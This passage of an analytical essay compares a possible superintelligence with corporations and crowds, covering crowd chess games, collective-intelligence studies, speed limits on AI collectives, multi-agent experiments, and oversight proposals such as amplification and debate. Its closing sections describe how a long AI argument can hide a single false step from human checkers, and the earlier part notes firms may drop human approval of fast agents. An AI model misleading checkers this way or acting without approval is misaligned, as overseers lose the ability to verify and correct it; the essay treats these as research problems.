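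A corporation has some knowledge of its own, in its records, its machines and its staff's habits. Grace points out that a factory's owner can use the ideas of the people who built it without being able to explain them. But much of what a company relies on, such as arithmetic, metallurgy and contract law, is also available to its rivals and employees. Stored knowledge therefore better explains why people today outperform Alice than why Boeing outperforms an engineer. It also makes it harder for an AI system to outperform people if it is only somewhat cleverer than one person. Grace argues that if one person adds almost nothing to the world's technology, a mind twice as clever adds only twice that tiny amount, and does not get technology that is twice as good.

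### Crowds against chess champions

Chess is a useful test of these ideas because a game has a clear result and is hard to divide among specialists. Arbital's article describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a company the size of Microsoft tries to play the board game Go in 2010, when the best players were still human. According to the article, the company could find its strongest player but would probably play little better than that person and lose to the world champion. The article also claims that business strategy is more like Go than like designing aircraft, and that corporations are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but the article mentions one real case.

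In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated chess player in the world, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. Four strong teenage players advised the crowd, which played whichever move received the most votes. This procedure had high throughput but a long delay, since the advisers had 12 hours to write their recommendations, the voters had 18 hours, and checking the votes took another six. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

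The game was close. Kasparov said he had spent more time analysing it than any other game. One of the advisers, fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, combined the crowd's analysis into a single tree of possible moves, and the voters followed her recommendation on every move from the tenth to the fiftieth. Analysts later proved that the position after the crowd's fiftieth move was still a draw with best play. On move 54, the other three advisers recommended moves that would have kept the draw, while Krush recommended one that lost, and the voters chose hers. The crowd had found good enough moves but failed to pick one, which is the problem of the imperfect judge. The game is an imperfect comparison of one mind with many, because the crowd used chess computers, and Kasparov sometimes consulted two other players and read the crowd's public discussion.

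Other crowds did worse. *The World*, a page on the chess website Chessgames.com, records that Anatoly Karpov beat an internet crowd in only 33 moves in 1996. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Vs. The World Hits 100,000 Participants, Breaks All-Time Record* that Viswanathan Anand beat nearly 70,000 players in 2024 and Magnus Carlsen beat a crowd of Norwegians in 2014. The usual lesson is that adding players doesn't make a group better than the best individual.

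A 2025 game complicates this lesson. Carlsen, by then the world number one, played more than 143,000 people and drew, as The Week in Chess reports in *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves*. According to Firstpost, the crowd played whichever move got the most votes, and each side had 24 hours per move. The pieces started in a shuffled arrangement, so memorised openings were useless.

In *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, the organiser's own report, TarjeiJS writes that Carlsen thought he was slightly better early on, played a little imprecisely, and then never got another chance. But the crowd nearly lost on the fifth move, when 35% of voters chose a blunder that would have given away a piece. It came within 700 votes of being played. By the organiser's count, the crowd cast 508,000 votes over 32 moves, or about 16,000 per move, so only about one in nine of the 143,000 players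 voted on a typical move. Five coaches, including a grandmaster, advised the players, and no organiser could have ruled out that some of those at home were using a chess computer.

The game was also only a draw, which is a common result between strong players. It does show that a crowd can play far better than most of its members, and about as well as the best player in the world when he is not at his sharpest. Carlsen overlooked in his joke that voting doesn't simply average the players' abilities. If many weak players scatter their votes over different bad moves, or follow good advice, the most popular move can be much better than the one the average voter would have found.

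A Chessgames.com team with over 5,000 members has a more impressive record. Sandler and Chessgames.com World Team (2011), in *Correspondence Chess*, report three wins, three draws and no losses against strong players, including a win against one former world correspondence champion and a draw against another. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use computers. Team members divided up the computer analysis and discussed plans in private forums. The team also credits human judgement, and in one win it played a decisive move outside the computer's top ten suggestions. Arno Nickel, the first grandmaster it beat, estimated that the team had played about 200 rating points better than he had.

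This is the best evidence that an organised crowd can outplay a single expert, but it comes from the team itself and covers only six games, and the team's computers may explain much of its success. The team admits to weaknesses that are typical of organisations. It struggled to keep to a plan in the opening, partly because people voted for their favourite moves and then left. One vote tied at 164 to 164, and the website's software chose between the moves at random. When one opponent insisted on a faster pace of one day per move, the team had less time to organise itself, which was its main strength. With enough time and good organisation, crowds seem able to match the best individuals and perhaps somewhat surpass them, but none of these games is evidence that a larger crowd would far outplay every individual.

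### Are some groups smarter than others?

In a more controlled study in 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues gave groups of three a set of tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) reports that groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and that a single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in their scores. Woolley and colleagues called this factor collective intelligence. It correlated only weakly with the average IQ of a group's members (0.15) and with the highest IQ in the group (0.19). Groups scored higher if their members took more equal turns in conversation and were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Groups with more women also did better, which the researchers attributed to women's higher average scores on the eyes test.

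If this is right, a manager could build a clever team without hiring the cleverest people. The factor also predicted how well groups did on a separate, more complex task. The correlation was 0.52 in the first study, of 40 groups, but only 0.28 in a second study, of 152 groups.

Later reviews disagree about whether the factor exists. Woolley's team combined 22 of its own studies, covering 1,356 groups, and again found that one factor explained 44% of the variation. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) combined 19 samples from various researchers, also with about 1,350 groups in total. Woolley and her collaborators had reproduced the factor every time they tried, but all independent attempts had failed at least in part. Across the eight samples with suitable data, the factor had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on other tasks, so it explained about 7% of the variation in that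 performance. The members' average IQ correlated even more weakly, at 0.06, but only five samples measured this, and three earlier and larger reviews had put the correlation at about 0.28. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect such effects reliably.

Other researchers question what the factor measures. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found that members' average IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups, which would mean that collective intelligence is mostly individual intelligence. Rowe, Hattie and Munro tested 85 students in 29 groups and found that two factors fitted the results better than one, though 29 groups is a small sample for choosing between statistical models. Some groups are probably better than others at a range of tasks, but it is much less certain that this has little to do with how clever their members are.

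Even if Woolley and colleagues are right, their result doesn't show how far a group can outperform its members, because it compares groups with other groups. *Collective intelligence in teams* treats research on this factor as separate from research on synergy, which is what a team gains from working together. A group shows weak synergy if it does better than its average member, and strong synergy if it does better than its best member. Suppose a quiz captain knows 18 of 20 answers and her teammates know about ten each. If they supply one answer she doesn't know but talk her out of three that she does, the team scores 16. That is much better than its average member but worse than the captain would have done alone, so the team shows weak synergy but not strong synergy.

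A team outperforms its best member most easily when its members know different things and can show one another who is right. When one member knows the answer to a riddle, the others can see that it is correct as soon as they hear it. It is much harder to show that a company should enter the Brazilian market, so the team may follow its most confident member instead of the one with the best judgement.

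### Tasks limited by the best individual

Grace's example of mathematicians who can solve problems of difficulty nine but not ten is an extreme case, because combining people doesn't help at all. An AI system that surpasses the best person has then surpassed any group of people. Chess without computers comes fairly close to this. A machine that could reliably beat Kasparov would probably also have beaten his 50,000 opponents if they had had no computers.

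Grace's example of the opposite is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It took a hundred thousand people several years, even though they included John von Neumann, whom other scientists regarded as almost superhumanly clever. An AI system slightly cleverer than von Neumann would not have replaced the other hundred thousand people. To outperform a corporation, an AI system would therefore have to be hardly any smarter than the corporation for some tasks and enormously smarter for others.

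When a task depends on the best individual, even a narrow lead can be a difference in kind on the production test. If no number of mathematicians working together can solve a problem of difficulty ten, hiring more of them won't close the gap, even though the AI system may be only slightly better than the best of them. More time might close it, because mathematicians build on one another's results. A problem that nobody can solve today may be only a nine for someone who starts from another thirty years of published work. Whether the difference remains one of kind depends on how long people have and how much the AI system improves in the meantime.

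## What could AI systems have that an organisation of people cannot?

Many of an organisation's limits arise because it consists of people, who all think at roughly the same speed, have to explain themselves in words, take decades to train, and have interests of their own. Software might escape some of these limits. Arbital's article suggests that, compared with a corporation, an AI system could think much faster, move far more information around inside a single mind, run more copies of itself as computing power became available, count on those copies to cooperate perfectly, and improve the algorithms that do its thinking. The article gives little argument for these possibilities. Some are more plausible than others, and not all would amount to a difference in kind.

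### Thinking faster

Under Amdahl's law, adding workers speeds up only the part of a project that they can divide among themselves. If every worker thinks k times as fast as a person, each step of reasoning takes 1/k of the time, including the steps that must be done in sequence, which no amount of hiring can speed up.

Projects also contain time that isn't thinking, such as waiting for cells to grow in a laboratory. Let w be the share of one person's time on a project that goes on waiting, s the share that goes on serial thinking, and d the share that goes on thinking that several workers could divide, so that w + s + d = 1. If N workers each think at k times human speed, they finish S times faster than one person would:

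S = 1 / (w + s/k + d/(kN))

The formula reduces to Amdahl's law when there is no waiting and workers think at ordinary speed (w = 0 and k = 1). The table applies the formula to a project that would take one person ten years, including one year of serial thinking. The AI workers are as skilled as the people but think 50 times as fast, so each does about a year of human work in a week.

| Workers | All ten years are thinking | Six months of the ten years are waiting |
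|---|---|---|
| One person | 10 years | 10 years |
| 1,000 people | 1 year | 18 months |
| One AI worker | 10 weeks | 8 months |
| 1,000 AI workers | 1 week | 6 months |

If the project is all thinking, one AI worker finishes it well before even a million people could, and a thousand AI workers finish it 50 times as fast as a thousand people. But if six months of the original ten years are waiting, the thousand AI workers finish less than three times as fast.

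As with Vinge's fast prisoner, speed alone makes a difference in kind only on the timing test, when someone needs the answer before people could finish the steps that must be done in order. How often that happens depends on how fast AI systems could think and how much of the work consists of waiting.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It consists of millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. These numbers, which he repeated in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), are part of his definition of powerful AI, not measurements of an existing system. He adds that slow software or the physical world may limit the copies.

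Amodei, a former biologist, thinks a shortage of ideas causes more of the delay in science than people assume. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but it took them another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He guesses that many more talented, creative researchers could make discoveries of this importance ten or more times as often. He also expects clever systems to find ways around slow experiments over time, for example by learning from cells in a dish what used to require live animals. If he is right, w is smaller than it looks and will shrink further. But he chose the CRISPR example, and a list of discoveries that people could have made sooner leaves out the ideas that failed when tested.

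### A company where a year passes every week

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed picture of a fast AI collective, meaning many AI systems that work together as an organisation. It is a forecast written as a story about an imaginary company, OpenBrain. By September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed. The copies form a "corporation-within-a-corporation", in which a year passes every week.

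That is as many hours of thinking as 15 million people could do, and each copy is also better at AI research than any human. Yet progress in algorithms speeds up only about 50 times, because OpenBrain doesn't have enough computing power to run the experiments its researchers think of. Similarly, in March of the story, 200,000 copies of an earlier system do the work of 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each sped up 30 times, but progress is only four times faster. In June, algorithms improve at ten times the normal rate, but AI as a whole improves only five times as fast, because about half of its normal progress comes from additional computing power, which still arrives at the usual pace.

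Even 50 times looks optimistic. By the formula above, faster thinking alone cannot speed research up 50 times if more than 2% of the original time went on waiting for experiments. Better researchers may need fewer experiments to learn the same amount, but then some of the gain comes from better judgement rather than speed. AI 2027 usefully illustrates how a fast organisation might be held up by slower processes around it. It isn't evidence that such an organisation will exist by a given date, and in July 2025 its authors pushed their median forecast back by a year and a half.

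### One large mind

When a company needs more thinking, it hires more people, and they have to tell one another what they have found. An AI developer might instead be able to build a larger mind, in which every part has access to everything. Suppose the police have a hundred witness statements and two of them contradict each other. A detective who reads all hundred might notice. If ten detectives read ten each, the odds are about ten to one that none of them sees both of the contradictory ones. They can still find the contradiction by comparing notes, but only if somebody thought the detail important enough to write down.

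Today's language models are also limited by how little information text carries, because they often reason by writing text and reading it back. Kokotajlo and colleagues calculate that each token (a word or piece of a word) carries only about 17 bits of information, while the model's internal state at each step contains thousands of numbers. A model that fed this state directly back into itself might pass on more than a thousand times as much information. In 2025, the researchers knew of no leading company that had built this feedback into its best models.

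Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), expects copies of an AI system to exchange their internal states directly, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". But he adds in a footnote that developers may want to keep communication in separate tokens, as in written text, because having to be brief forces a mind to work out what matters, much as managers make their staff keep things simple.

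For problems like the hundred statements, bandwidth is a difference in degree, because a bigger and more patient team of detectives could compare every pair. It would be a difference in kind only for a problem that can't be divided among people and requires holding more in mind at once than any person can. Arbital refers to problems that require "one BIG brain" but gives no examples.

### Copying a trained worker

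An AI developer pays to train a system once and can then run as many copies as its computers allow, whereas a hospital that has trained one surgeon must spend just as long training the next. If a system cost $1 billion to train and a company ran 100,000 copies, training would cost $10,000 per copy. Amodei expects that the computers used to train such a system could later run millions of copies of it.

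Dwarkesh thinks most people underestimate this advantage because they only ask how clever a single AI system will be. He imagines Google with a million AI copies of its most admired engineers, each with all the original's skill and judgement. The company could also copy whole teams that had worked well together. It could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who now has to rely on summaries and meetings for most of what he knows about Google. In theory, even a whole successful firm could be copied. Dwarkesh quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why excellent corporations don't clone themselves and take over every market, and answers that they consist of people, who can't be copied.

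Being able to copy an AI system is a difference in degree for ordinary skills. A company that wants another thousand competent accountants can find and train them, though it takes longer and costs more. For rare skills, copying looks more like a difference in kind, since a hospital cannot get a second copy of its best surgeon however much it pays. One AI system slightly cleverer than von Neumann would not have replaced the staff of the Manhattan Project, but a hundred thousand copies might have replaced many of them. They could not have replaced everyone, because much of the work was building and running enormous factories.

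Copies of an AI system are less useful for finding new ideas than for getting more work done, because they are likely to have similar ideas. Calling a million copies "a million geniuses" may therefore be misleading. In the model of the advertising agency, the best of a thousand independent suggestions scored 165, where an average one scores 100. If the quality of any two suggestions had a correlation of 0.9, the best of a thousand would score only about 120, and four independent people could match that. Nobody knows how high the correlation would be for copies of a future system, and developers can reduce it by training copies differently or giving them different information.

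### Do copies cooperate perfectly?

Amodei and Dwarkesh differ about how well copies would work together. Amodei says they could collaborate "in the same way humans would", perhaps with groups of them trained for particular tasks. His country of geniuses could therefore have misunderstandings and pointless meetings and still be very productive. Dwarkesh expects copies to work together far better than that. In the firm he imagines, a central AI system sends out specialised copies and later absorbs everything they have learned, and every employee pursues only what is good for the company. From the outside, the firm would look like a single intelligence. He says he is only 25% sure that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

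Copies of an AI system would cooperate perfectly only if they wanted the same thing and were good at pursuing it together. Being identical doesn't guarantee either. Arbital's paperclip maximisers have no reason to quarrel, because each wants there to be more paperclips and doesn't care who makes them. But two copies of an ambitious salesman might both want to be salesman of the year. Copies of an AI system could similarly compete for computing time if each aims to finish its own task or get a high score for its own answer. Whether copies share an aim depends on what the aim is, and developers can't yet reliably choose an AI system's aims.

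People who share an aim can still get in one another's way. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested whether the same is true of AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and act in several steps. The study compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of task, model and form of organisation. Single agents and teams had the same tools and roughly the same total amount of computing. In some teams, the agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. In others, the agents debated with one another, or a coordinating agent assigned the work, or both.

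The results varied widely between tasks. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the success rate from 35% to 63%, because one agent could study a company's official filings while others looked at the news or at its operations. On planning tasks in the computer game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, and agents working separately cut the success rate from 57% to 17%. To make a stone wall in the game, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and made the wall. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that they could all already see. Averaged over all the tasks and types of team, using a team lowered performance by 0.3%.

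Teams of AI agents performed roughly as one would expect human organisations to. They did better than a single agent when the work could be done in parallel and worse when it had to be done in sequence. They also tended to do worse when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because there was less room to improve and the agents still had to put effort into communicating. The agents in each team used the same model and had the same task, so they had no obvious conflict of interest, yet they still repeated between 41% and 50% of one another's subtasks.

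The experiment is a poor test of a future AI collective in some respects. Kim and colleagues used at most four agents, and their strongest models, such as GPT-5, dated from 2025. They also divided a fixed budget among the members of each team, so each agent could do less thinking than an agent working alone. This is the right comparison for someone deciding how to use limited computing power, but a company that hires three more people increases the total amount of thinking it can do. Their statistical model of performance accounted for only about 37% of the variation in results that were not used to fit it, so its general rules, including the 45% threshold, are rough.

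*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in larger teams of agents that built web applications. The title refers to a classic book on why adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. The amount of text each agent processed fell as teams grew to around eight agents, then rose as coordination took up more of the work. Processing more text raises computing costs, which a company might accept if computing were cheap enough and the larger team finished sooner. But the rise counts against the idea that copies can coordinate without extra work. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends that engineers learn from research on how firms grow, because adding agents, like adding employees, has drawbacks that can outweigh the benefits.

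AI systems may well get much better at coordinating. Even in AI 2027, where coordination eventually works very well, large organisations of Agent-2 copies are not very effective. OpenBrain has to train the next system by having it solve research problems with a thousand copies of itself. No company can make its staff rehearse a merger ten thousand times and keep only the habits that worked. If this sort of training succeeds, AI collectives might grow much larger than companies do before coordination problems outweigh the benefits of growth. For now, perfect coordination is a prediction, and the measurements suggest that copies of today's systems have many of the same problems working together as human colleagues do. A good test would be to increase the number of agents and the total computing power together, on tasks that need frequent communication, and see whether output keeps up.

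### Improving the thinker

A corporation can retrain its staff, reorganise its departments and buy better software, but it cannot redesign its employees' brains. Accounting, quality control and email have all made companies more capable, so Arbital is too harsh on corporate reform as a whole when it argues that companies' attempts to improve how they think tend to produce bureaucracy instead of better executives. But every such reform leaves the basic thinking to the same sort of brain. An AI system that can do AI research could help change the system that does the thinking, and the changed version could then do better research.

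Kokotajlo and colleagues describe one way this might work, in which developers repeat two steps. First, the developers use a lot of computing power to get better answers from a model than it would normally give, by letting it think for longer or by running many copies and keeping only the best results. Then they train a new model to reach the same answers quickly and with less computing power. The next round starts from this new model. AlphaGo, the program that surpassed the best human players at Go, learned in this way. It is as if a law firm could make each of its lawyers able to give in a minute the advice that forty of them had produced after a week of argument.

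The method needs a way to tell which answers are best. In Go the rules decide who won, and in programming and mathematics a computer can often check the result. Questions such as which market to enter are harder to check, so a model could be trained on badly chosen answers and learn to make the same mistakes faster. Self-improvement therefore still has the problem of the imperfect judge, except where answers are easy to check.

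AI systems already do much of the work of developing AI. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses a scale from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. By August, Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. At this level, AL4, Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least does large pieces under close direction, and none was at AL5.

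This is a fast change, but there are good reasons not to read too much into the number. Anthropic measured itself, using Claude. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model gave the ratings. A model could be too generous about work like its own, and people outside the company can't easily check. Rating tasks by level might also exaggerate how sudden the change was, because a modest improvement can move many tasks from "collaborates" to "leads" at once.

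The index also measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. If the 26% had taken 26% of everyone's time and Claude now did it instantly, and nothing else changed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude helps with most of the rest too, so the true speed-up could be larger, but the parts that still need people will limit it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people now have trouble reviewing code as fast as Claude writes it, and that Anthropic calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

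Around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. That is more than most corporations employ, although sharing a platform does not necessarily make the agents one organisation. Experts disagree about where this leads. At a July 2025 workshop described in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some participants thought that automated research could speed up AI development dramatically, while others saw AI as one more software tool for researchers.

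Of all the advantages on Arbital's list, the ability to redesign the mind that does the thinking differs most clearly from anything a corporation can do. More employees, more time and better management would not give a company this ability unless it developed AI systems. But the ability would not necessarily produce a large advantage. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, a system might redesign itself many times and end up only somewhat better, whereas the gap could grow very large if improvements make further ones easier. People still supervise all of the work that Anthropic measured, so its index doesn't show what would happen if they stopped.

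### If intelligence is social

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) disagree with treating an organisation as a clumsy substitute for a bigger mind, as the comparison has done so far. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, they argue that intelligence has always come from interaction between different points of view, and that the popular picture of one enormous mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong. They attribute earlier leaps in intelligence to new ways of thinking together, such as language, writing and law, rather than to better individual brains. In their example, a Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts without understanding what the whole system did for the economy, so the system was in effect more intelligent than he was. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people interacting with even more AI agents, in something more like a city than a single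 mind.

Evans and colleagues draw some of their evidence from the reasoning that AI models write out before they answer. They report that in two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, this reasoning reads like a conversation between several people who question and correct one another. Nobody trained the models specifically to reason this way, but rewarding them for correct answers was enough to produce it. When the researchers strengthened this conversational pattern, they found that it helps explain why these models do better on hard problems.

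This result suggests that disagreement is useful for thinking, but it doesn't show that the disagreement has to be between separate minds, so the paper's conclusion goes too far. A novelist can write a convincing argument between six characters alone. The voices in a model's reasoning share one memory and the same training, and they never have to wait for a reply. That is quite close to the single mind with high internal bandwidth on Arbital's list.

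The historical argument is stronger. People today outperform Alice, the Stone Age genius, mainly because they can draw on what other people have worked out, and language models likewise learned from a vast amount of human writing. A very capable AI system would probably still have some use for specialists, criticism or a division of labour. The results of Kim and colleagues partly fit this view, since how the agents organised themselves often mattered a great deal, although a single agent did best on several kinds of task.

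If advanced AI does turn out to resemble an institution, it could still be a superintelligence, provided it outperforms people by enough. The resemblance would make the comparison with corporations more useful, because AI collectives would have departments, rules and internal disputes, and people know something about managing those. It would also weaken the idea that all the copies act as one. But it would not make the members of the institution any more like employees. An existing government could hardly hire enough people to match a ministry whose officials think 50 times as fast as ours, can each become a thousand officials within hours, and receive new brains every few months. Evans and colleagues themselves describe agents that split into copies, give each copy part of a problem and then recombine the results, which no employee can do.

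The remaining difference in kind therefore lies mostly in the members themselves rather than in how they are organised. It includes faster serial thinking when time is short, the ability to copy skills that are too rare to hire, and the ability to change how the members think. The size of each advantage is still uncertain, and the advantage from perfect unity may not exist.

Evans and colleagues expect institutions that mix people and AI agents, in which different AI systems check one another and people keep a role throughout. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described a similar future, in which a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or 100,000 while people still decide its direction. If people use AI in this way, humanity becomes much more capable, and much of the gap between it and a superintelligence might remain one of degree.

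People would be the slowest part of such a company. If a manager takes one working day to approve a decision, agents that think 50 times as fast wait the equivalent of ten working weeks. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain has good reason to keep its human researchers involved in June 2027, because research would slow by half without them. By September they can barely follow what is going on, and they relate to the AI systems as a board of directors does to the company below it. A competitor that let its agents proceed without approval would save a lot of time. Whether people keep a real part in these institutions may therefore depend more on whether anyone is willing to put up with the delay than on whether intelligence is social.

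## Could an AI think things that people cannot follow?

A manager whose AI agents think 50 times as fast as she does could catch up with them, given enough time, if they thought the way people do. Waiting wouldn't help her if some of their ideas were beyond human understanding. This would be the clearest difference in kind between a superintelligence and a corporation, because a corporation can only use ideas that somebody in it can have. But writers on the subject disagree about whether ideas beyond human understanding could exist. It also isn't obvious what following an idea involves, since a cook can follow a recipe without knowing why baking powder makes a cake rise.

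### The comparison with apes

Bostrom's case for quality superintelligence relies on a comparison between people and other animals. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same kinds of cells. Yet chimpanzees could never work out how to insure a ship, however many of them tried and however long they had. They also couldn't tell a good insurance policy from a bad one, so they would fail the recognition test as well as the production test. If a fairly modest biological difference puts so much beyond chimpanzees, another difference might put as much beyond us.

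Chimpanzees can't follow some human ideas, which shows that one kind of mind can have ideas that another can't follow, but this is weaker evidence that some other mind could have ideas that people can't follow. The crucial difference may be that people, unlike chimpanzees, can describe an idea in words, write it down and let somebody else improve it a century later. Perhaps any species that can do this will reach every idea eventually, and a cleverer mind would only get there sooner.

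In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch calls people "universal explainers" and argues, roughly, that a superintelligence might have much more speed and memory than people but that they could still follow all of its thoughts. Part of his case comes from Alan Turing's work in the 1930s. Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and showed that one such machine could imitate all the others given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil, a rulebook and enough paper can do everything this machine does. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has made a similar argument. An AI system running on a computer carries out a computation, so a person could in principle carry out the same computation by hand.

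### Calculating a word by hand

Suppose, for illustration, that a language model performs a trillion arithmetic operations for each word it writes, though real models vary a great deal. A person who did one operation per second, without sleeping, would need a trillion seconds for one word. The table compares this person with all 8 billion people on Earth, unrealistically assuming that they could divide the arithmetic for each word perfectly.

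| Who does the arithmetic | One word | A memo of 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 31,700 years | 31.7 million years |
| 8 billion people | About 2 minutes | About 35 hours |

The real crowd would be much slower, because much of this arithmetic has to be done in sequence and people would have to pass results around the world. They would also make mistakes, and even if each person got only one operation in a million wrong, there would be a million errors for every word.

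But suppose that everything went well and the memo contained brilliant advice about tax. The crowd would have produced that advice without anyone in it needing to understand it. Someone who has spent two minutes multiplying decimals can't tell what the memo is about. The philosopher John Searle used a similar story in 1980, about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook and never learns the language. Searle wanted to show that a computer doesn't understand language just because it runs the right program. The comparison with the crowd holds whether or not he was right about computers.

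Turing's result therefore doesn't show that people could understand everything an AI system thinks. It also does little to show that people could produce what the system produces. The 8 billion people would need a copy of the AI system's program, so they would be serving as its computer rather than matching it by their own efforts. If building a superintelligence doesn't count as matching one, running one by hand shouldn't either.

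Deutsch could accept all this, because he further claims that people can understand anything that can be explained. Turing didn't prove that claim, and whether it is true depends on what counts as an explanation. A child who adds up the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time will get 5,050 after 99 additions and may have no idea why that is the answer. Another child notices that 1 and 100 make 101, as do 2 and 99, and that there are 50 such pairs. The second child has less to remember, can see why the answer is right, and can do the same for the numbers up to a million.

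The computation behind a brilliant memo may have a short explanation of this kind, in which case people could follow the idea even though they could never follow the arithmetic. But nobody knows whether every useful idea has such an explanation. If the shortest explanation of a plan took a thousand years to read, people could understand any line of it but could not feasibly understand the whole plan. That would be a difference in kind under the definition used here, though Deutsch would still be right that people could in principle understand everything in the plan.

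### Splitting a thought into small steps

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a way to divide hard thinking among people so that each of them understands their own part. Someone with a difficult question breaks it into easier ones and passes them to helpers, who can break them up again. A mayor who wants to know whether to build a tram might ask how many people would use it, what it would cost and what else the city could do with the money. The helper working on cost might ask other helpers about the price of rails and the wages of drivers. Eventually each question is small enough for one person to answer in a few minutes, and the answers go back to whoever asked the questions until the mayor gets a recommendation.

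If each question is split into ten, six rounds of splitting produce a million small questions. At 15 minutes each, answering them would take 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano et al., 2018) therefore proposes training an AI system to give the answers that a person with helpers would give. Copies of this system then serve as the helpers, and the developers repeat the process, much as AlphaGo's developers did. The hope is that the final system can reason far beyond any individual, using only steps that a person could have taken.

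The plan assumes that hard thinking can be split up in this way, but some of it may not be. A doctor who has seen thousands of rashes may recognise a rare one at once without being able to list the signs. Someone who works on a chess problem for 15 minutes and then leaves doesn't become a strong player, and it isn't clear that many such people with good notes could together play as well as one.

Ought, a research non-profit, tested the idea on people. In one experiment, programmers took turns working on a puzzle for ten minutes each and could leave only their code and notes for the next person. The teams solved some of the puzzles, although each newcomer had to spend much of their ten minutes reading. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought tested something closer to checking. Participants judged arguments about film reviews, but each saw only a single step. Together they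 did better than chance at telling good arguments from bad ones, but still made many mistakes. A whole film review takes only a few minutes to read, so splitting up the work seems to lose something even when the material is easy. These were small, early experiments, and better instructions might have helped.

People can also miss an error in an AI's argument when they check it carefully. Suppose an AI system claims that a 600-digit number is prime. If it isn't, it must have a factor between 2 and its square root. The system argues that there is no factor in the lower half of that range and none in the upper half, then divides each half again, and so on. After about a thousand rounds of division, each piece contains a single number, which a person with a calculating program could check. If the original number is really the product of two large primes, the system's claim is false for exactly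 one of these pieces. Checkers could examine pieces at random for the rest of their lives and find nothing wrong.

Suppose a long argument wrongly concludes that a very large number is prime by ruling out its possible factors piece by piece. A critic might know that the argument is wrong, because a quick test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. But to point to the false piece, the critic would have to find a factor, and nobody knows a practical way to do this on an ordinary computer if the number is long enough and well chosen. The critic can still win here by showing everyone the quick test. The problem is worse when the critic has good reason to doubt a conclusion but no short proof that it is false. *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), by Beth Barnes and Christiano, describes such cases, which came up in practice debates, where neither the person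 making a long argument nor the critic can find the flaw in it.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

Most people would need several minutes to find two whole numbers larger than one that multiply to 8,633, but they could check in seconds that 89 and 97 do. In computer science, NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where a "yes" has evidence that a computer can check quickly, even if finding that evidence might take extremely long. "Quickly" means that the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size (polynomial time).

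Formal proof makes use of this gap. Mathematicians or AI systems write out an argument in such small steps that a computer program can check each one with a few fixed rules. A proof by a genius is no harder to check this way than an equally long proof by a student. So people can pass a version of the recognition test on work they could never have produced, provided they trust the program and know what the proof is supposed to show.

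Many questions have no such convenient evidence. If someone claims that White can force a win from a certain chess position, one winning game doesn't prove it, because Black might have played better. With 30 possible moves at each turn and 40 turns, there are about 10⁵⁹ possible games. But if two perfect players disagree about the position, the one who thinks White can win can play White against the other, and spectators only have to watch that one game to see whether White wins.

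Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei extended this idea to arguments in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems give different answers to a question, and each attacks the other's case. When one challenges a claim, the debate moves to that claim, and this continues until the remaining dispute is simple enough for a human to judge. In their mathematical version, a judge who works in polynomial time and can only check one system's evidence can decide questions in NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, though perhaps only after an extremely long time. Computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, but no one has proved it.

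The result depends on the strong assumptions that the debaters play perfectly and want to beat each other, and that the judge is right about the last small step. The argument about the 600-digit number suggests why perfect play matters. A perfect debater would know the factor and could lead the judge to the false piece, but a real one might not.

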